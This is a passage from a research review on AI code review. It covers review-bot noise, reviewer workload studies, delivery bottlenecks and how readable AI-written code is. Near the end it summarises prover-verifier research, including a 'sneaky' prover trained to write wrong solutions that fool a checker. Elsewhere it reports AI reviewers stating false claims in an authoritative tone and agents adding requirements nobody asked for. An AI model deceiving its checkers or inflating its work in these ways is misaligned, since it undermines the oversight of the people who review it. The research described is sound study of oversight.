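Chowdhury and colleagues tried to measure how much of what review bots write is worth reading. They had found that developers merged coding agents' pull requests less often when only bots had commented, and wanted to know whether noisy comments were the reason. They took the 98 bot-only pull requests that were closed without being merged and sorted the comments on each into signal and noise.

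A comment counted as signal if it contained keywords about serious problems, such as crashes, security holes or changes that would break other programs, or about design, performance or maintainability. The signal ratio was the share of comments that counted as signal. It was 30% or less in 59 of the 98 pull requests (60.2%). Copilot's ratio averaged about 20%, and 12 of the 13 bots averaged below 60%.

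The researchers scored only abandoned pull requests, and the comments on merged ones may have been just as noisy. The study therefore does not establish their conclusion that noise contributes substantially to abandonment.

Another result in the same study is evidence against noise as the cause. When bots outnumbered people among the reviewers but at least one person took part, developers merged 63.2% of pull requests and abandoned 14.5%. They abandoned 21.6% when all the reviewers were human and 34.9% when all were bots. If noisy comments drove people to give up, developers should have abandoned many pull requests wherever bots did most of the reviewing. The results fit better with the idea that pull requests fail when no person takes an interest in them, though the mixed group had only 117 pull requests and the study did not score the comments on them.

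The keywords are also a rough guide to which comments are useful. Ben's comment that `end_date` is the first unpaid day, and that Ana should use `<`, could easily have counted as noise because it mentions no crash, security hole or design problem. The researchers manually checked the comments that matched their keywords, but acknowledge that the method can miss useful comments that don't contain them. The ratio is also unstable for pull requests with few comments, since a pull request with one comment can only score 0% or 100%. The study is reasonable evidence that bots write many comments about minor matters, but weak evidence of how those comments affect a project.

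### Length, clarity and repetition

A vague comment on Ana's change might read: "Potential boundary issue in date comparison. Consider reviewing the logic to ensure robust handling of edge cases." She would have to work out which edge case it meant and then search for the rule. A better comment would read: "`end_date` is the first unpaid day (see `billing.py`, line 40), so `<=` gives a free day. Use `<`." Ana can check this one more quickly, mainly because it cites the line that will show her whether the claim is right or wrong.

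The evidence for including specific code in review comments is stronger than the evidence for keeping them short. Sun and colleagues found that longer comments were only slightly less likely to lead to a change. The association was −0.24, weaker than the 0.3 they treat as meaningful, and length was not among the ten most important factors for AI comments alone. The amount of code in a comment mattered more. Developers addressed 23.2% of valid AI comments that were more than half code, compared with 4.2% of those with no code. For human comments, the figures were 89.9% and 71.2%.

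Where a tool puts its comments may also affect whether developers act on them. Developers addressed 6.5% to 19.2% of the valid comments from tools that attached them to a particular block of changed lines, and 0.9% to 4.2% of those from tools that commented on a whole file, which leaves the developer to find the relevant lines. These comparisons don't prove that placement or more code in the comments caused the difference, because the tools also differed in other ways and problems with short fixes are easier to illustrate with code. All the tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families.

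A comment that is easy to read can still take a long time to check. *ConceptRM* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that AI reviewers often present false claims in a persuasive, authoritative tone. Junior developers may accept these claims, while senior developers spend considerable effort disproving them. Ready-made replacement code carries a similar risk, because Ana can apply it with one click before deciding whether the problem is real. Anthropic suggests requiring the reviewer to cite a file and line for any claim about how the code behaves, rather than inferring the behaviour from a name. The citation gives Ana something to check, and the requirement should also stop some false alarms before she sees them.

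Duplicate comments waste time even when they are correct. If Ana has already read that her comparison is wrong, a second comment saves her nothing, so its value in OpenAI's formula is minus the time she takes to recognise it. Repeated reviews can also take up developers' time. Smale and colleagues explain that Bugbot by default re-reads the whole pull request after every upload, and can raise problems in code it had previously passed. Teams can now limit it to what has changed since the last review. Anthropic recommends suppressing new minor findings after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone", and suggests limiting each review to five minor comments with a count of the rest. These limits save attention, but restricting a second review to the new lines can leave a serious bug undetected if the first review missed it. Limiting only the minor comments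 avoids most of that risk.

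## Whether AI review reduces the load on human reviewers

An AI reviewer can save Ben time on every pull request and still leave him with more reviewing than before, because his colleagues now use coding agents and submit more changes. One can write the average load on each reviewer as:

*L* = *N* × *h* × *t* / *R*

Each reviewer's average monthly load is *N* × *h* × *t* / *R*, where *N* is the number of pull requests the team opens in a month, *h* is the share that a person reviews, *t* is the average time people spend on each of those, and *R* is the number of people who review. AI coding tools increase *N*. An AI reviewer can lower *h* if the team merges some changes without human review, and it can lower *t* if it catches mistakes or explains the code before the human reviewer opens the diff. It can also raise *t*, because somebody has to check its findings. If *N* doubles while *h* and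 *R* don't change, *t* has to halve to keep the load the same.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use, so the conditions were unusually favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

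The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase whatever its cause, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level.

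Human review covered a smaller share of this larger total:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by people without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests even though the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. The total had tripled, so the number with a human review rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about 1.6 times as many of these pull requests to cover (3.1 × 0.76 / 1.5), and would have had to spend 37% less time on each to keep the same load. This is a rough estimate because a change can have several human reviewers. He and colleagues put the increase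 in load at 2.0 times, but they divide the growth in all pull requests by the growth in reviewers, which includes changes that no person reviewed.

The study did not measure how long people spent on each review, but many reviews seem to have become lighter. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether those reviewers read carefully and found no problems or only glanced at the change and missed them. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers must have spent more time in total, read less closely, or both.

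He and colleagues found that changes the company had labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of correction. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests had this label, and the company had begun to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval. The researchers conclude that the company kept pace by letting some changes skip human review rather than by reviewing faster.

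This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. The AI reviewer may have caught what people used to catch. Or human review may never have caught many defects of this kind, which would fit the small share of review comments about defects that Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft. The counts of undone changes and bug fixes both miss defects nobody has noticed yet, and neither covers service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain. They are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but can't rule out a slow decline.

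The study also cannot isolate the AI reviewer's effect on human reviewers, because it had no comparable group of teams working without one. Without AI review, the company might have had a longer review queue, or it might have merged the same changes with no review.

### What developers at Microsoft reported

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft, most of them chosen because they did a lot of code review, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on pull requests. The survey ran in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses, from about 9% of the people invited.

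AI review was already close to universal there. In the survey, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, 82% had used AI for their own reviews, and only 1% had done neither. Most said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, versus 4% who said it had lowered it) and had made them faster (68%, versus 11% who said slower).

Among the same developers, more than three times as many agreed as disagreed that it was difficult to keep up with reviews. While 22% said keeping up had become easier since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% said it had become harder.

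The researchers then tested whether people who used AI review more found it easier to keep up. They measured whether respondents had ever used AI for review, how often they used it, whether they had seen AI comments on pull requests they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up, or with a smaller increase in difficulty since AI-assisted coding began. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who had not (effect size 0.16).

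### Why AI users can be busier than non-users

This correlation would appear even if AI review worked well, as long as the busiest reviewers were the most likely to use it. Suppose Ben doesn't use AI and reviews 10 pull requests a week at half an hour each, for a total of 5 hours. His colleague Carla gets 30, which would take her 15 hours, so she uses an AI reviewer that cuts her time to 10. A survey would show the AI user with twice the load of the non-user, even though AI saves her 5 hours a week.

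Newman and colleagues warn that their correlations do not establish cause, but they think it more likely that a heavy review load leads people to adopt AI than that AI causes the difficulty. Their interviews suggest that this does happen. One developer said he had built his review agent because reviews were arriving so fast that he could have spent eight hours a day on them.

Comparing users with non-users also misses any benefit that both groups share. If a bot catches Ana's mistake before Ben looks at her change, Ben saves time whether or not he has used AI for review. Since 93% of respondents had seen such a bot, there were few others to compare them with. A team that clears its queue faster may also submit more changes, which could use up the time saved.

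None of this shows that AI review reduces the load. There would also be no correlation if AI review made no difference, and the 68% who said they were faster may have misjudged their speed. Even if they were right about each review, the number of reviews could have grown enough to increase their total review time. A fair test would switch an AI reviewer on for randomly chosen teams, record how long people spent reviewing, and count the defects that turned up later.

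AI reviewers are poorly suited to solving some of the problems that human reviewers reported. The table shows how often respondents encountered each problem and how many thought it had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding arrived.

| Problem | Met at least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
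| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

An AI reviewer can find a wrong comparison in a large change, but it doesn't make the change smaller, and an author who doesn't understand her code still can't answer questions about it. One interviewee described trying to coach an author's AI through review comments, and said that responsibility had shifted from authors to reviewers. However, reviewers said that change descriptions lacked context less often than before.

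AI review adds some work. Respondents reported having these problems at least half the time: AI comments that missed important issues (54% of respondents), comments that were too long or complex (53%), worry that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI (46%), and comments that were difficult or slow to verify (28%). One interviewee avoided running an AI review on a colleague's pull request because whoever ran one had to verify all of its comments.

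The remaining human work may also be more tiring. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. If an AI reviewer deals with the missing checks and unused variables, Ben is left with questions like whether customers should lose access at midnight. These are a better use of his time, but they tire him more than spotting typos for the same length of time. More than half (56%) felt more drained by review than before, while 24% disagreed. The survey can't separate the effect of this shift from that of the growth in volume.

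Respondents also chose the changes to their team's way of working that had helped most. The most popular, which 27% put in their top two, was expecting authors to review their own code before submitting it, by hand or with AI. Giving reviewers more context about the author's intent came next, at 26%. Self-review moves work from the reviewer to the author, but the same check should take the author less time because they already know what they were trying to do. These are opinions about what helped, and the study did not measure whether the load on reviewers fell in teams that made these changes.

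### Faster decisions and "review smells"

The time a team takes to close pull requests is easier to measure than its reviewers' workload. In an early study, *Automated Code Review in Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues examined an AI review tool at the appliance maker Beko in 2024. The average time to close a pull request rose 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although developers resolved a high share of the tool's comments. Closing time includes waiting, so reviewers may not have spent longer on each change. The tool also used models that are now old.

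More recent tools have coincided with faster decisions in many projects. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects from May 2022 to February 2026. (The same group made the comparison of human and AI comments in 300 projects.) They divided each project's history into three periods: before any AI reviewer took part, with simple AI reviewers that only comment on the changes they receive, and after the first agent joined. An agent can look up other files, run tools and check its findings.

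The projects fell into three groups. The table gives the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed.

| How the project adopted AI review | Share of projects | Pull requests with an agent reviewer, last period | Days per 1,000 lines, before AI | Days per 1,000 lines, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 36% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Heavy use of simple AI reviewers from the start | 22% | 93% | 5.4 | 5.3 |
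| Little use until agents arrived, then heavy use | 32% | 76% | 10.4 | 5.9 |

The drops of 2.5 and 4.5 days were statistically significant, but the early adopters' change of 0.1 days was not. The early adopters were already the fastest, so they may have had less to gain.

Dividing decision time by the number of lines makes large and small changes comparable, but it can also show an improvement when decisions are no faster. A 100-line change decided in one day scores 10 days per thousand lines. If an agent makes the same change in 200 lines and the decision still takes one day, the score halves to 5. The share of pull requests over 500 lines stayed flat, so longer changes are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But the projects were not randomly assigned to their groups, and other things changed over these four years too.

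In some cases, a faster decision suggests less human work. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the change. In 75% to 95% of these pull requests, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. In one of them, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. That reviewer saved time, but partly by approving a fix without reproducing the bug.

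Zhong and colleagues also counted "review smells", which are signs in a review's record that it may have gone badly. They looked for six, including a decision that took more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines and a missing description. Before AI reviewers arrived, 81% to 84% of pull requests already had at least one smell. The share rose significantly only among the early adopters, from 83.6% to 91.6% with simple AI reviewers, and then fell to 88.0% after agents joined. While projects were using AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had a smell, compared with 78% to 94% of those in which AI took part.

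This seemingly serious cost of AI review comes mainly from one smell, Review Buddies. A pull request has this smell if the same reviewer handles at least half of its author's pull requests. The concern is that an author who always goes to the same colleague gets a narrow range of opinions. Review Buddies appeared in 16% of the pull requests reviewed only by people, 60% of those involving simple AI reviewers and 53% of those involving agents.

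A single AI account that reviews everything produces this result almost by definition. Suppose Ana submits ten pull requests. Ben reviews four and two other colleagues review three each, so nobody reviews half of them and none has the smell. If her team adds an AI reviewer that comments on all ten through one account, all ten have the smell, even though the same three people still review the same changes and Ana gets one more review of each.

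Reviews involving conventional bots showed a similar pattern before any AI reviewer had joined these projects. In two of the groups, reviews by people and a bot were almost four times as likely to have the Review Buddies smell as reviews by people alone, after allowing for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience. In the early adopters' group, they were about eleven times as likely. The smell's written definition counts only people and AI reviewers, so the bots shouldn't have triggered it. Either the count included them anyway, or the projects and changes that attract bots also tend to have a regular reviewer. Either way, a high rate of Review Buddies is weak evidence of harm from AI.

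Another smell, Lack of Review, errs in the opposite direction. It means that nobody except the author took part in the review, but an AI reviewer counts as a participant. If Ben stops reading Ana's changes and only the AI reviewer comments on them, the record shows no lack of review. A better measure would be whether the number of different people reviewing each author's work falls after a team adopts AI review.

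Zhong and colleagues reasonably worry that using one model on every change may narrow the range of faults that reviews catch. That would matter most where AI comments replace human ones. Their smell counts cannot show whether this happened, because the researchers treat an AI reviewer that joins three people the same as one that replaces them.

### Proposed causes

Agarwal and colleagues looked for explanations in what practitioners write about AI and code review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, sampled 3,100, and had a language model label the claims in each. They then built a diagram by hand from these labels, showing 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 links between them.

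Most accounts begin with the volume of changes to review. When the same number of reviewers get more changes, they read each one less closely. One practitioner wrote that an engineer who reviews 200 AI-generated pull requests in a sprint (a work period of a few weeks) is "skimming, not reading". Heavy loads also tire reviewers and make them less willing to review carefully. If a team responds by spending more of the day on review, its developers have less time to write code, which many of them prefer to reviewing.

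This can compound, because if Ben hurries a review today, he will know less about the code he reviews next month. He will then need more time to reach the same confidence, or have to accept less confidence. In the formula at the start of this section, cutting *t* now would raise the *t* needed later, so the load could keep growing even after the number of pull requests levels off.

Practitioners also say that when authors accept an agent's code without much thought, they can't explain the reason for its design, and reviewers have to work one out themselves. Answers in the Microsoft survey about authors who could not explain their changes are consistent with this.

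When AI review replaces a human reviewer, practitioners agree that changes get through faster, but they disagree about whether the code gets better or worse. When it assists a human reviewer, it can make that person faster or more thorough. In both cases, practitioners worry that people will stop reading the details and no longer understand how the program behaves.

The diagram helps interpret statistics on speed because it separates several reasons why a team might get through more reviews. Its reviewers may have become more skilled, they may be reading less closely, or the team may be letting changes bypass them. Only the first clearly gives the team the same checking for less work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the growth in silent approvals is consistent with less careful reading, and the automatic approvals clearly bypass people. On GitHub, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues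 found that human review of agents' changes rose, but they also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' code over time and commented on less of it. The trend may depend a lot on what each team requires.

Practitioners therefore disagree about how review policies affect waiting times. Requiring a person to approve every change adds delay, while requiring human approval only for risky changes can shorten the wait for the rest. The second policy deliberately lowers *h*, and its safety depends on how well the team can tell in advance which changes are risky.

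These claims come from people who chose to write in public, including vendors and enthusiastic early adopters, and a language model may have written some of the posts. The number of posts that make a claim is weak evidence of how many developers share the experience. Agarwal and colleagues present their diagram as a proposed theory for others to test. For now, it is mainly useful for showing which mechanisms a study would have to measure separately.

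### Whether review is the bottleneck

Managers often want to lighten the load on reviewers so that software reaches customers sooner, but some practitioners object that review isn't what delays it. Suppose a pull request waits four hours for Ben and then five days for the next scheduled release. Removing the review would shorten the total wait by about 3%, and if the release date is fixed, the customer would get the change no sooner. In a team that releases each change as soon as it merges, those four hours might be most of the delay.

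Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies using data from Jellyfish, a firm that tracks the work of software teams. According to Jellyfish's summary of a preliminary version of the study, AI made coding faster with no apparent loss of quality, but the number of features shipped did not rise significantly, and there was no visible shift to more valuable work.

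This is consistent with a bottleneck at review or almost anywhere else. Besides code review, Jellyfish lists requirements, design decisions, testing, deployment and coordination between teams as possible bottlenecks. It adds that developers may have used the time saved for more testing, more thorough reviews or repairs to old code, none of which counts as a feature. Jellyfish also says pull requests in its own data are moving through the process faster. If so, review was probably not the main constraint for many of its customers. At the company with the doubling target, however, the wait for a substantive review grew and never returned to its earlier level.

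*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap between coding and releases among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%, but the gains were much smaller for finished releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not.

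Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human steps in the process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other, is 0.25. That is low. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If both inputs also have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, output is:

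*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* is the AI's contribution and *H* is the human contribution, and both start at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. No amount of AI work could raise it by more than 26%. Under these assumptions, making agents write code faster raises output very little once human work is the limit.

The human contribution in this estimate covers much more than review. MIT Sloan's account of the research divides development into six stages, from writing code to releasing the product, and quotes Demirer saying that some of the bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them. An AI reviewer helps with one stage, and its effect on delivery depends on how long changes wait at the others. Even merging can involve more than waiting for a reviewer. One developer interviewed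 by Newman and colleagues said that he could produce five pull requests a day, but that he was held back by restarting builds and looking after the pull requests, as well as by the feedback.

A team can find out whether review is delaying its changes by recording how long they wait for a reviewer, for tests and for release. An O'Reilly article recommends making code review more rigorous rather than faster, and a team whose finished changes wait days for release can give its reviewers more time with each one. Reviewers may be overloaded even if review delays nothing, since they can keep the queue short by working late or by approving changes they have barely read.

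## How readable AI-written code and its descriptions are

How long a reviewer needs to check a change depends partly on how easy the code is to read. AI-written code scores about as well as human-written code on automatic measures of readability. But coding agents often write more code than the task needs, and the reviewer has to check the extra code even if it is clear.

### How researchers measure readability

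The most direct way to measure readability is to show developers short pieces of code and ask how easy each one is to read. This is expensive, and readers disagree. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that a novice may want more comments, while an experienced developer may care more about concise names and simple logic. Ratings also record only impressions. Developers could rate Ana's first version of `has_access` as perfectly clear without noticing the free day. Testing their understanding would take a separate experiment.

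A trained score is a program's prediction of how people would rate a piece of code. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built one from 61 candidate features covering the wording of names and comments, the layout of lines, how much information the text packs in, and how the code looks on the page. The best versions matched the labels on 74% to 78% of 360 pieces of code that people had labelled as readable or not.

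Such scores may be less accurate for AI-written code. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of AI-written code, cites a test in which scores trained on human code matched developers' ratings of AI-generated Java only to a limited degree. (Kadam is the review's only author, works for a software company, and used language models to select the studies and extract their results.)

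Complexity counts need no human ratings. The best known, cyclomatic complexity, starts at one and adds one for each decision in the code, such as an `if` or a loop. It ignores names and comments, so `has_access` would score the same if Ana had named it `f` and its inputs `a` and `b`. Complexity counts may also mostly measure length. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which complexity measures added little information after the researchers controlled for length.

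Other formulas are meant to reflect a reader's experience more closely. The Maintainability Index combines cyclomatic complexity with the number of lines and a count of the symbols used. Cognitive Complexity gives extra weight to decisions nested inside other decisions. Kadam cites an analysis of about 24,000 ratings in which people tended to take longer to understand code with higher Cognitive Complexity scores and to rate it as harder. The results were mixed on whether people understood lower-scoring code more correctly.

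Some researchers now use a language model to rate readability instead. In one test in Kadam's review, the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings was 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Another study found that AI judges scored longer explanations of code higher, while developers preferred shorter ones.

None of these methods checks whether the code is correct. For example, replacing `<=` with `<` in `has_access` fixes Ana's bug but doesn't change the complexity count.

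### How AI-written code compares with human code

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues used their score to compare human and AI-written Python on 2,735 tasks. The human code was 1,000 functions from real projects and 1,735 popular solutions from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. All of it dated from before 2022, so that people would have written it. Five models wrote code for the same tasks. The table shows how often each model's code scored higher than the human code.

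| Model | Real projects | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 64.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 60.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| All five | 57.5% | 51.2% |

The models had a small but statistically significant advantage overall (an effect size of 0.104, where 1 is the maximum). They did better against code from real projects than against LeetCode solutions, perhaps because the LeetCode solutions were the ones with the most user votes, which makes them a stronger standard. Human code varied less in readability from task to task.

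"Comparable" here means similar on a score that is wrong for about a quarter of human code. The models' training data may also have included some of the human solutions, which would make the models' code more similar to them. Ye and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't matter because developers get the same code in practice, but it makes the comparison a weaker guide to how models write code for new problems.

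Human and AI-written code had similar average readability scores but different faults. For each task, Ye and colleagues paired the human code with the most readable of the five models' answers. Two of the researchers then read 1,000 of these pairs and recorded what was wrong with the lower-scoring code in each. Human code most often lacked necessary comments or had an inconsistent style. AI-written code was most often too complex for what it did, followed by having comments that repeated the code. Poor names were about equally common in both. The paper reports far fewer faults than 1,000 pairs would suggest and doesn't explain why, so the order of the faults is more reliable than their frequency.

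The readers also found three problems in the AI-written code that were not on their original list: calls to unfamiliar libraries with no explanation, variables that duplicated each other's purpose, and blank lines that separated nothing. An AI-written version of Ana's function with some of these faults might look like this:

```python
def has_access(subscription, today):
    # Check whether the customer has paid
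    payment_status = subscription.paid

    # Check whether the subscription is still running
    is_running = today <= subscription.end_date

    # Combine the two results
    access_result = payment_status and is_running

    # Return the result
    return access_result
```

Every line is easy to follow, but the comments add nothing to the code. A reviewer needs to know that `end_date` is the first unpaid day, and no comment mentions it.

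Ye and colleagues picked the best of five answers, so these faults remain even in the models' most readable code, and typical output may have more of them. The study also looked only at single functions of up to 100 lines, which hides problems that involve the rest of the codebase. It found very little repeated code inside the models' functions, for example. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) examined whole pull requests and found an average redundancy score of 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Conventional measures showed almost no difference between the two groups, partly because 85% of the changes had a complexity score of zero. These measures can also miss duplication because a duplicate function may be as simple as the original.

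### What prompting changed

Ye and colleagues also tested whether developers can get more readable code by changing their prompts. They wrote 16 prompts for each of 328 short programming problems, adding or removing seven kinds of information. Claude 4.6 answered all 5,248 prompts, and the researchers kept the 5,024 answers that passed their tests.

Two additions to a bare task description raised the readability score: a description of the desired style and a list of things to avoid. The only removal from a full prompt that made a significant difference was the function signature, which gives the function's name, its inputs and usually their types. Worked examples, a precise account of inputs and outputs, and telling the model to act as an expert had no significant effect, whether added or removed. All seven prompt elements together explained less than 30% of the variation in scores.

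Some of the gain was predictable, because code scores higher for tidy layout and good naming, which are typical contents of a style description. Kadam used different measures and found that asking four models for higher-quality code increased the number of maintainability problems that analysers reported, and barely changed complexity or the ratings of AI judges. Both results can be true if the instructions improve how code looks but also lead models to write more of it, which gives an analyser more to flag.

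Style instructions may also fail to keep code from getting worse as a program grows. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, a test in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. Quality instructions made the first version less wordy and better structured, but the code then got worse at the same rate as without them.

Agents have a mixed record at making existing code more readable. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) measured code before and after commits in which agents tried to improve readability. The agents mostly tried to simplify logic and explain it better, but the number of lines and the cyclomatic complexity both rose strongly, and the Maintainability Index fell. These measures may be too harsh. Splitting one long function into three, as AI tools did with the kernel code that Torvalds couldn't follow, adds lines and raises the total complexity count by two, because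 each function starts at one. Still, a large rise in complexity is a reason to check whether a commit meant to simplify the logic did so.

### Length and clarity

Review time depends on both the length of the code and its clarity, and short code can still be hard to read. AI-written code is often clear, but so long that reviewers lose the time its clarity saves.

A developer writing for LogRocket specified an API endpoint that registers new users, then wrote it by hand and had Claude Code write it too. His version took 29 lines and Claude Code's took 186. Claude Code had put each check in its own function, with a description and labelled inputs. He estimated that his own version took about 3 minutes to review and Claude Code's took 8 to 12.

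By these figures, he read his own code at about 10 lines a minute and Claude Code's at 16 to 23. Either each AI-written line was quicker to review or he read it less closely, but there were more than six times as many lines. He also reports that with hand-written code he would ask what was missing, while with Claude Code's he asked whether all of it was necessary.

Extra code can also add requirements that nobody asked for. One of Claude Code's functions checks the user's name. It is a few lines long and easy to follow for anyone who knows Python, but it accepts only unaccented letters, spaces, apostrophes and hyphens, so it would reject the name José. The hand-written version checks only that there is a name. A reviewer could easily approve the longer version because it looks more thorough.

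This is one person's test of two small tasks, with rough timings, and he already knew his own code. Other evidence on length is mixed. In SlopCodeBench, agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects. An earlier study in Kadam's review found that models' solutions to short, self-contained problems were shorter but more complicated than the reference solutions. Short exercises leave little room for extra error handling and helper functions, so agents may be more likely to write unnecessary code when the task is open-ended.

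### Differences between coding agents

Agents also differ in how they write code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code that five agents and human developers had added in pull requests. In the median Claude Code change, 7.6% of the added code was comments, compared with 6.5% for Copilot and 4.2% for Cursor. The median changes from Codex, Devin and human developers had no comments. Claude Code nested its code four levels deep, compared with three for everyone else, and its median pull request changed 495 lines. Apart from the gap in comments, most of these differences were small, and larger tasks may explain some of Claude Code's extra nesting.

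Agents also divide their work into commits differently than people do. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. Devin split its pull requests into significantly more commits than people did, and Codex into fewer. With separate commits, a reviewer can follow a change one step at a time, but she can also end up reading code that a later commit replaces.

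Developers' accounts cover newer models, but they are opinions and sometimes contradict each other. Some describe a model that reviews well but writes code that is hard to read. Formation's *Claude Code vs Codex*, an undated company blog post, comes closest to a direct comparison. It calls Codex the most exhaustive reviewer available, but reports that engineers who did not know which tool had written the code preferred Claude Code's in 67% of comparisons and Codex's in 25%. These figures are second-hand, and a preference for "cleaner" code doesn't show that the code was quicker to review.

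A developer who works on complex Python codebases made an earlier complaint about Codex in a comment on Hacker News (2025), posted on 26 December. He wrote that Codex uses its own style and doesn't adjust to the code around it, and he preferred Claude for this reason. Code like this can be readable by itself and still slow down a reviewer who is used to the project's conventions.

Another user had the opposite preference with later models. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, a blog post written after Claude Opus 5 came out, calls Claude Fable 5 often very good but "too verbose for my taste" and Opus 5 good but "hard to read". The blogger had moved most of his work to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He used the models for research and writing as well as coding, so his complaints may be about their prose.

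In July, Flores and Vijay (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* that GPT-5.6 Sol also found more problems than earlier OpenAI models when they ran it in CodeRabbit's review system. They were writing for CodeRabbit. These accounts don't establish that strong reviewers write less readable code, because people used different model versions for different work. A team can learn more by having two models make the same change to its own codebase and timing the reviews.

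### Whether readable code is less likely to be correct

The idea that models might have to give up some correctness to write readable code comes largely from research on mathematics. If they did, teams would face a hard choice between correctness and readability.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

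The researchers then tried to train a model to write solutions that were easy to check. In each round, a small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, then wrote solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong ones that did. The next verifier trained on both kinds, so it became harder to fool.

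After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and more of the answers were correct. But the model still got fewer right than the one trained only for correctness, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the first model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

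Kim and Lee then largely removed this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learned only to solve problems, and the other learned to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier could check them. Accuracy was 57.0% before the rewriting and 56.9% after. Their version of the older method, in which one model did both jobs, reached only 22.3%, though they suggest it might have done better if the model could reason privately before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

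Neither study tested code, which Kirchner and colleagues used only to illustrate the problem. The second approach would also be riskier with code. A rewritten maths solution still ends in one answer that is easy to compare with the original answer. If an agent rewrites a program to make it clearer, customers will use the rewritten version, and tests can compare the two versions only on the cases somebody thought of.

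Gao and colleagues looked for the trade-off in code. They gave a model pairs of examples that differed in one respect, such as clear and obscure names, and recorded how its internal state differed between the two. They could then steer the model towards clearer names without retraining it by adding this difference to its internal state as it ran. They did the same for more comments and lower cyclomatic complexity, and adjusted the three directions to interfere less with each other.

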